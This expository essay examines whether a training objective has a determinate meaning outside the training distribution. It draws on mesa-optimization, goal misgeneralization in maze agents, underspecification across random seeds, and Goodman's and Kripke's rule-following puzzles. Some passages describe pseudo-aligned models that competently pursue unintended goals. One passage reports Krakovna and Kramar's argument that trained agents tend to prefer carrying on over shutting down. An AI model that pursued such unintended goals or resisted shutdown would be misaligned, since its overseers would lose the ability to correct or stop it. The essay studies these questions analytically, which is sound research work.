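# Whether a training objective has a determinate meaning beyond the training distribution

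## What a training objective is and where it is defined

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out its behavior by hand. Engineers choose a general form for the program, usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the program, or *model*, scores better on a measure called the training objective. The objective is a loss that penalizes wrong answers in supervised learning, and a reward that credits good outcomes in reinforcement learning. Both assign numbers to what a model does on particular occasions. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers want, and much of the writing on it compares a trained model with its objective in situations that training never included. Whether that comparison makes sense depends on what the objective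 is and where it is defined.

### Loss in supervised learning

Supervised learning starts from examples with answers attached, such as a hospital's X-ray images, each with a radiologist's verdict of "fracture" or "no fracture". In the notation of the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the training set $S = \{(X_1, Y_1), \dots, (X_n, Y_n)\}$ holds $n$ such pairs, where $X_i$ is an input (an image) and $Y_i$ is its label (the verdict). A hypothesis $h$ is any function from inputs to labels, and a neural network with its parameters held fixed is one. The loss function $\ell(Y', Y)$ gives the penalty for predicting $Y'$ when the label is $Y$. The average loss of $h$ on the training set is then

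$$\hat{L}(h,S) = \frac{\ell(h(X_1),Y_1) + \ell(h(X_2),Y_2) + \dots + \ell(h(X_n),Y_n)}{n}.$$

If a model gives the right verdict on three of four X-rays, and the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, its average loss is 1/4. Training searches for a hypothesis that makes this average small. Statisticians call the average the empirical risk. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as minimizing empirical risk over sets of neural networks.

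The hospital already has verdicts for its old X-rays, so it wants a low loss on new ones. To connect the two, the theory assumes that all pairs of X-ray and verdict, old and new, are independent draws from one fixed but unknown probability distribution $p(X,Y)$, the *training distribution*. The expected loss, $L(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)]$, is the average penalty over all the cases that distribution could produce, weighted by their probability. Nobody can compute it because $p$ is unknown. But by the law of large numbers, the average loss of a fixed hypothesis over a sample approaches its expected loss as the sample grows. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* says this gives "some hope" that minimizing the sample average will roughly minimize the expected loss.

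Even the expected loss leaves out most conceivable inputs. The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the set of outcomes that it can produce. When the outcomes are discrete, the support contains exactly those with a probability above zero. Digital images of a fixed size are finite in number, so if each image $x$ has a single label $y(x)$, the expected loss is a plain weighted sum:

$$L(h) = \sum_{x} p(x)\, \ell(h(x), y(x)).$$

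Suppose the hospital treats only adults. Then $p(x) = 0$ for every X-ray of an infant, so the infant's term in the sum is zero regardless of what the model answers or what a radiologist would have said. Ten times as many adult X-rays would bring the sample average closer to the expected loss but would add no information about infants. Much the same is true of rare cases in practice. An image with a probability of one in a billion belongs to the support, but a training set of a million images has only about one chance in a thousand of containing it. The term *off-distribution* covers inputs that the training distribution never produces and inputs that it almost never produces.

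The loss function $\ell$ returns a number for any two labels, so if the model predicts "fracture" and the label is "no fracture", the loss is 1 whatever the image shows. The loss has no value for the infant's X-ray because that image has no label. A radiologist could supply one, but the resulting value would depend on a new judgment that played no part in training. Such inputs do occur in practice. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) notes, as one limit of empirical risk minimization, that users ultimately judge a model under a deployment distribution, which may differ from the one behind the training data.

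### Reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no answer key. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of *policy* or *agent*, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot body, and receives numbers in return. At each time step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and a reward follows. The expression $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that the policy $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards along the way is a trajectory. The return from step $t$ onward, in the notation of *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is

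$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

the sum of the rewards $r$ that arrive after step $t$, up to the end of the episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The objective $J(\theta)$ is the expected return: the average over all trajectories that the policy might produce. In any environment of interest that average is out of reach, so algorithms estimate from samples how $J$ changes with the parameters. The earliest algorithm of this type is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. *Engineering morphogenesis of cell clusters with differentiable programming* (2024), a paper that applies the method to simulated clusters of cells, writes out both of its steps, which in a more compact notation are

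$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,\,t} G_t^i\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t^i \mid s_t^i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \hat{g}.$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the estimate of the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which the expected return rises most steeply. The sum runs over every step $t$ of every trajectory $i$, and $N$ is the number of sampled trajectories. The state and action at step $t$ of trajectory $i$ are $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$, and $G_t^i$ is the return that followed. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log probability of that action in that state most steeply. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the arrow means that the new value of $\theta$ replaces the old. In effect, the algorithm raises the probability of every action the agent took, in proportion to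 the return that followed. Practitioners often subtract from $G_t^i$ a baseline $b(s_t)$, an estimate of the usual return from that state. Actions that did worse than usual then become less probable.

For example, an agent at a fork might turn right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ this probability is one half, and the gradient of the log probability is 0.5 for a right turn and −0.5 for a left turn. The agent plays two episodes, turning right for a reward of 1 and then left for a reward of 0. The estimated gradient of the expected reward is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 1 + (-0.5) \times 0) = 0.25$. With a learning rate of 0.4, $\theta$ increases to 0.1 and the probability of turning right rises to about 52.5 percent. The calculation doesn't include the reason for the reward, so the update would be the same whether the agent was rewarded for reaching a door, a red object,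 or a tile with certain coordinates.

A run of REINFORCE uses only the rewards the agent received, not the whole reward function. Its update formula contains returns, which are sums of those rewards. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that sampled states and actions replace the random variables in the exact gradient, and the sampled return replaces the expected one. Suppose two reward functions have the same value at every state and action visited in training but different values elsewhere, and one training run uses each, with the same initial parameters and random draws. The first batch of trajectories is the same in both runs, so the rewards and the update are the same, and so is every later batch. The two runs therefore end with identical models. This remains true with a baseline, as long as the algorithm fits it to returns the agent received. The setting also makes little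 difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same update for language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

The training distribution is harder to specify in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning because it depends on both the environment and the policy, and the policy changes with every update. An agent that learns early to favor right turns will seldom go left, so rewards on the left will seldom affect later updates. Many policies also give every action some small probability, so the distribution's support can formally include many situations that no actual run reached.

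### Base, mesa- and behavioral objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) proposed terms for how a training objective relates to the model that training produces. The *base optimizer* is the training algorithm, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to select among possible models. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected return. Evan Hubinger described the base objective as "basically, the loss function" in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP.

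The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training algorithms meet this definition, and a trained network may too, if it runs a planning procedure of its own. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion by which it chooses its outputs is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective or train a model to supply it, but the mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion training found that performed well.

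Many models have no mesa-objective because they do not search. Hubinger guessed on AXRP that OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, was mostly a collection of heuristics with little search, although anyone watching it would say that it was trying to win. The paper calls the objective that a system's behavior appears to optimize its *behavioral objective*. More formally, this is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, would recover. The concept is so broad that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, though Hubinger and colleagues grant that knowing this is not useful.

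The paper compresses the relation between the two inner and outer criteria into a pair of equations, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own lights:

$$\theta^{*} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_{\theta} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)).$$

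$O_{\text{base}}$ and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ are the base and mesa-objectives, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that a model with parameters $\theta$ computes, and $\theta^*$ is the set of parameters that training selects. The base optimizer scores the policy, and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects the score only through the behavior it produces. Once training ends, the model no longer depends on $O_{\text{base}}$, and its outputs follow from its internal workings alone.

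*Outer alignment*, as originally defined, is the match between the designers' intention and the base objective, and *inner alignment* is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Later authors have redefined both terms. A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on past training data but not robustly on data it may encounter later.

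### The maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy example. Engineers train an agent to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective, $O_{\text{alt}}$, is 1 if the agent reaches something red and 0 otherwise. The two always agree in the training mazes, and many other objectives would agree with them there too. The engineers then put the agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. The agent is robustly aligned if it reliably heads for the blue doors, and pseudo-aligned if it reliably heads for the red objects, since it is then using its maze skills to pursue something other than the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that the agent might also wander without reliably reaching either, in which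 case it has not generalized.

Training on the distribution in which the agent will work may not avoid the problem. Filan raised this option with Hubinger on AXRP, pointing out that theorems already bound how much worse a model can do on fresh samples from its training distribution. Hubinger replied that the bounds assume training and deployment samples come independently from the same distribution, which he finds quite questionable. The world keeps changing, if only because the date advances. Continuing to train during deployment does not remove the difficulty either, since the model has to act on each new input before anyone can score what it did. This seems right, but it shows only that new inputs will keep arriving, and many of them may be similar enough to old ones to cause no trouble.

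The verdicts in the story depend on how the paper states $O_{\text{base}}$. It uses the phrase "reached a door", which plainly applies to blue doors. The agent's updates used a list of ones and zeros, and that list alone does not rank the agent that seeks doors above the agent that seeks red things. The paper comes close to this issue when discussing related work, where it notes that it can be hard to determine the "correct" objective (quotation marks in the original) from only a sample of that objective's output on training data. It also warns that a model trained directly to predict the base objective would still be underdetermined off-distribution. In both remarks, the paper assumes that the objective has outputs beyond the sample.

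### Three things that "the training objective" can name

"The training objective" can refer to the values assigned in training, which are the losses on the $n$ examples or the rewards in the sampled episodes. It can also refer to the rule or process that assigned those values, such as a piece of code or a radiologist giving verdicts. Or it can refer to what the designers intended, for instance that the agent should find its way out through a door.

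They are easy to distinguish in the maze. Suppose the engineers implemented the reward with a color sensor, because in their mazes a red reading always came from a door.

| Where the agent ends up | Value assigned in training | Value the sensor rule would return | Value the designers meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a red door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At a bare gray wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At a blue door | none | 0 | 1 |
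| At a red object that is not a door | none | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows occur in training, and there the three columns agree. The assigned values always match the rule, since the rule produced them. They can differ from what the designers meant, even on the training data, if a radiologist makes a mistake or the reward code has a bug. But where the feedback was correct, no training example distinguishes the three. The bottom two rows have no assigned values, and the sensor rule and the designers' meaning give opposite answers. In many real cases, the last two columns would have gaps too. A program may have no defined output for an input that its authors never planned for, and designers who never thought about blue doors may have meant nothing in particular about them.

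The 2019 definitions leave open which of these the base objective is. "Whatever criterion the base optimizer was using" could mean the assigned values, which are all that entered the updates, or the rule that produced them. Outer alignment compares the base objective with the designers' intention, so in that definition the base objective cannot be defined as that intention. Robust alignment compares two objectives across distributions, so the base objective must have values outside the training distribution as well.

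A rule that supplies such values and keeps every value assigned in training is an *extension* of the objective. "Reached a door" and "reached something red" are both extensions of the same list of ones and zeros. The training data may fit several extensions equally well, which is called *underspecification*. Some further fact about the code, the people or the learner may still make one of them the objective. If there is no such fact, the stronger condition of *indeterminacy* holds. Asking whether a trained system still agrees with its training objective on an input unlike any it was trained on therefore raises the question of whether such a fact exists and, if so, what it is.

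## Underspecification: many objectives fit the same training data

In mathematical terms, the record of training is a partial function, a rule that covers only part of its domain. Let $X$ be the set of all inputs, $D$ the subset that received values in training, and $f$ the function that returns those values. In this notation, an extension of $f$ is any function $F$ on the whole of $X$ with

$$F(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

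This condition restricts $F$ only inside $D$, so $F$ can take any value outside it. For example, infinitely many curves pass through the points $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, but only one straight line does. Someone who is sure that the line is the right extension is relying on a restriction on which functions to consider, which the two points do not supply.

### The maze in full

The maze example from Hubinger and colleagues is simple enough that we can list every extension. Only two properties matter, being a door and being red. Training left two of their four combinations without a value, namely blue doors and red things that are not doors, such as a red ball. Each of these can take the value 0 or 1, so there are four extensions.

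| Objective | Red door (training) | Gray wall (training) | Blue door | Red ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reach something red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reach something that is red and a door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach something that is red or a door | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a maze with one blue door and one red ball, an agent pursuing the first objective goes to the door, and one pursuing the second goes to the ball. An agent pursuing the third has nothing to gain and may do anything, and one pursuing the fourth can go to whichever is closer. All four agents could have had perfect scores in training.

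Hubinger and colleagues discuss only the first two objectives, but the other two also matter for judging their agents. The third is arguably the most cautious interpretation of the training data, since it rewards nothing that training did not reward. The agent that heads for blue doors and the agent that heads for red balls both score 0 in the new maze if the third is the base objective, and both score 1 if the fourth is. The agents' scores therefore differ only under the first two objectives, and nothing in the training data favors any of the four.

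If $n$ unseen inputs could each have the value 0 or 1, there are $2^n$ extensions. Twenty unseen inputs allow 1,048,576 extensions, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If values can be any real number, a single unseen input allows infinitely many. Counting extensions doesn't help identify the right value, because for any one unseen input, exactly half of the binary extensions assign 1 and half assign 0.

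More data from the training distribution does not help with inputs outside its support, just as more X-rays of adults added no information about infants. If labels are binary and $m$ inputs lie outside the support, each labeling of the support can be extended to those inputs in $2^m$ ways, which no sample of any size can distinguish.

A single maze with a blue door and an assigned reward would reduce the four extensions to two, but only if we treat all blue doors as one input. Strictly, each image of a blue door is a separate input, and the reward for one doesn't determine the reward for the others unless someone has already decided that color and being a door are the properties that matter. Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in philosophy with the invented color "grue" and the invented operation "quus", which match green and addition in every case examined so far.

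### Goals that fit a trained agent's behavior

Extensions have to fit the values that training assigned. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a related set of goals that have to fit the trained agent's actions instead. The paper divides the states of an environment into $S_{\text{train}}$, which the agent visited during training, and $S_{\text{ood}}$ ("out of distribution"), which it did not. A reward vector $\theta$ assigns a number to each state. The *training-compatible goal set* $G_T$ contains every $\theta$ for which the trained agent's action in each state of $S_{\text{train}}$ has the highest expected reward. In CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the end of every training level, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

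The goal set and the set of extensions overlap but are not identical. A reward of 2 for red doors and 0 for everything else does not extend the maze record, which assigned 1, but it makes the same actions best and so belongs to $G_T$. Krakovna and Kramar observe that shuffling the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change any reward the agent received, and conclude that the shuffled vector stays in $G_T$. This follows only if the agent cannot reach unvisited states from visited ones. If an agent always turned right at a fork and never saw the left passage, a large enough reward at the end of that passage would make the right turn second best, so a vector with that reward would be outside $G_T$. The red-door mazes meet the condition because no sequence of turns in them leads to a blue door.

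Krakovna and Kramar use the set to predict whether an agent will shut down or carry on in a situation unlike any in training. The shutdown state yields its reward only once, whereas a state that the agent can return to yields its reward repeatedly. If the agent discounts later rewards lightly, shutting down can therefore be best only if its reward exceeds that of every such state. If shutting down is best under some reward vector $\theta$ in the set, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these states gives another vector in the set, under which carrying on is best. With $n$ states to return to, each vector that favors shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favor carrying on. So among the goals that favor one option over the other, at least $n/(n+1)$ favor carrying on, which is at least 90 percent if $n = 9$.

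The proof is short and relies heavily on assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. They assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from $G_T$, that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, and that the new situation offers no way back to any training state. The random pick seems the least realistic. A proportion of goals can be treated as a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of them, but learning algorithms are much more likely to produce some of the functions that fit their data than others.

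### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

Some members of $G_T$ differ only in notation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated such differences from those that can affect behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. Amin and Singh write $K(E, \pi)$ for the set of reward functions under which an agent's policy $\pi$ is optimal in a known environment $E$. This set generally has many members, so observing the agent in one environment does not identify the reward.

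Part of the ambiguity is *representational unidentifiability*. In Amin and Singh's setting, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change which policies are best. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same choices as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in every environment built on those states. Representational unidentifiability also includes a reward of zero everywhere, which no observation can exclude because it makes all behavior optimal. Amin and Singh regard all ambiguity of this kind as superficial.

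*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions fit the observed behavior but would call for different behavior in another environment. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid of squares that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or another square, $y$, may also have value, and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged grid, the agent goes to $y$ instead when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, which shows that $y$ has value and puts limits on how much.

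Each new environment shrinks the set of candidates, because the reward function must lie in $K(E, \pi)$ for every environment observed so far. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the environment's dynamics at will can recover all the rewards to within an error $\epsilon$, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. This takes a number of experiments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states. The result holds for any agent whose rewards are not all equal. In their simulations on 10-by-10 grids, with rewards between 0 and 10, the best estimate from any single environment was off by more than 5 at some square.

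Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the feedback in training was correct. Langosco and colleagues argue that it can result from experimental unidentifiability, when the agent doesn't meet a situation that separates its own objective from the intended one until after training. In the maze, "reach a door" and "reach something red" are two objectives that training doesn't separate but a later situation can, while rewards of 1 and 2 for reaching a door differ only representationally.

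The comparison fails in one respect, because Amin and Singh assume that the agent under observation has a true reward function, so each experiment reveals more of something that already exists. If engineers put their trained agent in a maze with blue doors, they learn more about its behavioral objective (what the agent pursues) but nothing about the value of blue doors under the base objective. For that, they would have to look to the reward code or their own intentions.

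### Models with equal test scores and different behavior

Most of the evidence on underspecification concerns models rather than objectives. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with failures that occur because the training data favor the wrong solution. For example, if surgeons drew ink marks around the skin lesions they judged cancerous, the most accurate model on those images has to use the ink. Models from the same procedure should then all fail in the same way, whereas models from an underspecified procedure can fail in different ways, depending on choices that seemed unimportant.

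A simulated epidemic shows how this happens. The standard model divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible, infected and recovered, and the number of infected, $I$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I}{N} S - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $S$ is the number of susceptible people, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal this difference and nothing else about the two parameters. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ the rate is 0.2 per day, and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ it is also 0.2. Yet the first epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5 percent. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by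 gradient descent and obtained predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, depending on where the algorithm started its search for $D$.

They found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photos, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies of a larger classifier trained on more data were more accurate but still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images against 0.1 on ordinary ones. The effect was weaker on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in varied settings, where the ResNet-50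 copies' standard deviation was only 0.2 points, about twice that on comparable ordinary photos.

Average accuracy can also hide differences that matter to users. D'Amour and colleagues trained language models to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured how strongly each model associated each profession with women. The correlation between this measure and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models that differed only in their random seeds.

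The widest range of accuracy comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence entails another, using a dataset called MNLI. All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. On new MNLI examples, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on a second dataset, HANS, with sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning. For example, a model has to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50.

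Most of the HANS categories showed much less variation than this one, but the variation here seems to be more than noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the better and worse generalizers among the 100 models occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Training seems to have produced two kinds of solution, one that uses syntax and one that mostly checks for shared words, with nearly the same MNLI accuracy.

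Later work on language models trained from scratch found more mixed results. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token predictions differ between models trained with different random seeds. As training proceeded, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on frequent words than on infrequent ones, as one would expect if data determine a model's behavior mainly where data are plentiful.

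*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found more stability when it tested small language models on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations, with three seeds each. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and in nine cases out of ten the gap was at most 0.160. Three seeds may miss an outlier that 100 would reveal, but the result suggests that large variation is far from universal. Models with similar scores can still use different mechanisms. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of a 14-million-parameter model learned to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words at about the same pace, but the components most important for the task were in different layers in different copies.

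### Whether there is a right answer to miss

In the epidemic and in the tests of meaning, a right answer exists outside the training distribution, though a model may fail to give it. The simulated epidemic has a true $\beta$ and $D$ because the researchers chose them, and a pixelated photo of a dog still shows a dog. It is less clear that a right answer exists for the agent in a maze with blue doors.

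McCoy and colleagues' experiment is a case of underspecification without indeterminacy. Their 100 models fit the MNLI data about equally well, so the data don't determine how to treat swapped subjects and objects. But the label "entailment" has a meaning independent of MNLI, and English grammar and logic determine how it applies to the doctor and the lawyer. The model that scored 0.0 percent was therefore wrong in every case, even though its training scores did not distinguish it from the best one. This verdict assumes that the objective is to judge entailment correctly. If the objective were only to match the training labels, there would be no basis for calling any of the 100 models wrong on HANS.

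Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment in which a right answer is much harder to find. They trained an agent in mazes where a yellow diagonal line gave the only reward, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked its way. As with the doors, four extensions fit the training data. The reward might be for yellow things, for lines, only for things that are both, or for things that are either. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization on the condition that the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later study of the same setup, describes the goal in the test maze as "now ambiguous".

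Some further fact might settle the matter, such as how the reward code identifies its target or what the researchers intended. But the test maze contains no yellow line for the code to detect, and researchers who wanted an agent to reach yellow lines may have had no view about gems. If they now said they had meant lines all along, they might be remembering an intention or forming one. If they are forming one, and the code doesn't settle the matter either, the objective was indeterminate about the gem when training ended. In that case the training data also underspecified the objective, because an objective is indeterminate only if at least two extensions of it fit the data.

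Variation between seeds therefore cannot be used to test for indeterminacy. McCoy and colleagues' models differed widely on a question that has an answer. Langosco and colleagues describe the behavior in each of their experiments as consistent across seeds, including the one with the gem, where there may be no answer. Outputs can also be consistent when instructions are ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined coding models that wrote ten programs for each incomplete description of a short programming task. All ten programs were indistinguishable in what they computed on 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the incomplete tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model. The ambiguity here is in a prompt rather than in training data, and the benchmark counts one reading as correct. Even so, the agreement among programs gave users no sign that the description allowed another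 reading.

The two conditions also call for different remedies. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists deal with underspecified models by using outside information, such as measurements of the virus in patients to help estimate $D$ and surveys of social contact to help estimate $\beta$. This works because infections have an actual duration, even if early case counts don't reveal it. Engineers could likewise add training mazes in which red lines earn a reward and yellow gems do not, and the agent would probably learn to prefer lines. But they would first have to choose those rewards, and the original training data would have fit the opposite choice just as well.

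## Whether any finite record can fix a rule

Four extensions fit the red-door mazes because training never separated being red from being a door. Two arguments from twentieth-century philosophy suggest that every finite set of examples has the same problem, however varied the examples are. Nelson Goodman's argument is about which predictions the examples justify, and Saul Kripke's is about whether anything makes one rule the rule that a person meant.

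### Grue and prediction

Goodman presented his puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Let $t$ be some future moment, such as the start of 2100. An object is *grue* if it is observed before $t$ and is green, or is not observed before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first observed in 2101 will be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second.

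Everyone expects it to be green, and the puzzle is what justifies this expectation. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a companion word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if observed before $t$ and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so to them the definition of green would be the one that mentions a time.

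For a trained agent, Goodman's puzzle is about what engineers can expect the agent to do. A thousand successful runs to red doors support both the prediction that it will go to blue doors and the prediction that it will go to red balls. Engineers with a good reason to prefer one prediction would have solved the puzzle for their agent, but they still would not know which of the two objects it should go to.

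### Quus and meaning

Kripke's argument comes from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He attributes it to an imaginary skeptic and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, doesn't endorse it.

Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. The skeptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, *quus*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

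$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers are correct for both plus and quus. The skeptic agrees that the suggestion that she meant quus is wild, but if it is false, some fact must make it false.

1. If she means addition by "plus", every question of the form "x plus y" has a correct answer, including those she has never considered.
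2. If she means addition rather than quaddition, some fact makes this so.
3. Her past answers are not that fact, since they fit both.
4. Every other candidate, such as an instruction she remembers or her tendency to answer in a certain way, also fits more than one rule or leaves her meaning a mystery.
5. So there is no such fact, and she does not mean addition rather than quaddition.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. She might say that she learned to add by counting. To add 68 and 57, she would count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The skeptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting on every heap she has dealt with so far. Any instruction that ruled out quounting would contain more words that the skeptic could reinterpret. Designers who write "reward the agent for reaching a door" face the same regress over the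 word "door".

One way to stop the regress is to say that meaning addition is a basic state of mind, not made up of anything simpler. Kripke finds this desperate, because a finite state of a finite mind would somehow have to contain the answers to infinitely many sums. John McDowell instead rejects the assumption that people must interpret a rule before they can apply it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Miller develops this into the view that training in a practice lets people apply a rule directly, without further inference. This view is plausible for people who add, but it assumes a practice in which answers are already right or wrong, and a list of rewards is not such a practice.

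The skeptic allows the woman a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behavior, so his argument does not depend on missing information. For a trained agent, the equivalent would be a complete log of every reward and a transcript of everything the engineers ever said or thought about it. If the argument succeeds even then, the objective is indeterminate, whereas Goodman's puzzle would show only that the data underspecify it.

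Kripke's argument also casts no doubt on mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57 regardless of what anyone means, and it is the right answer to the woman's question only if her "+" stands for addition. Similarly, the function "reach a door" has the value 1 at a blue door regardless of what anyone thinks, but it is in doubt whether that function is the training objective.

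### Machines that break down

In a 1984 lecture, Kripke considered whether a calculator escapes the argument, since it has a fixed mechanism and no intentions to misremember. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes the lecture from a transcript. The lecture argued against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program. A program for multiplication is an abstract object that covers numbers of every size, but any physical machine has limited storage and will eventually wear out. Even an idealized machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot multiply numbers of every length, though it can add numbers of any length digit by digit, because it only has to remember what to carry.

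Burgess defines "nultiplication" as giving the product when the inputs are below some number $N$ and zero otherwise, where $N$ is larger than any number that a person or machine will ever try to multiply. No actual output will therefore distinguish it from multiplication. We can't rule out nultiplication by saying that a calculator *would* give the product of enormous numbers if it never malfunctioned, because a malfunction is a failure to do what the machine should be doing, and that depends on the program. A machine that prints 5 for 68 + 57 is malfunctioning if it is an adder but working correctly if it is a quadder. According to Burgess, the physical facts can establish only that a machine is malfunctioning *considered as* an implementation of a given program.

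In practice people settle the matter by asking whoever built the machine, and Burgess thinks we overlook the problem because people build computers. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, argues that asking the programmer concedes the point, because the answer then comes from the programmer and not from the machine's physical properties. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues, however, that with one minor refinement the usual definition of computing for physical machines can survive Kripke's objections without becoming circular.

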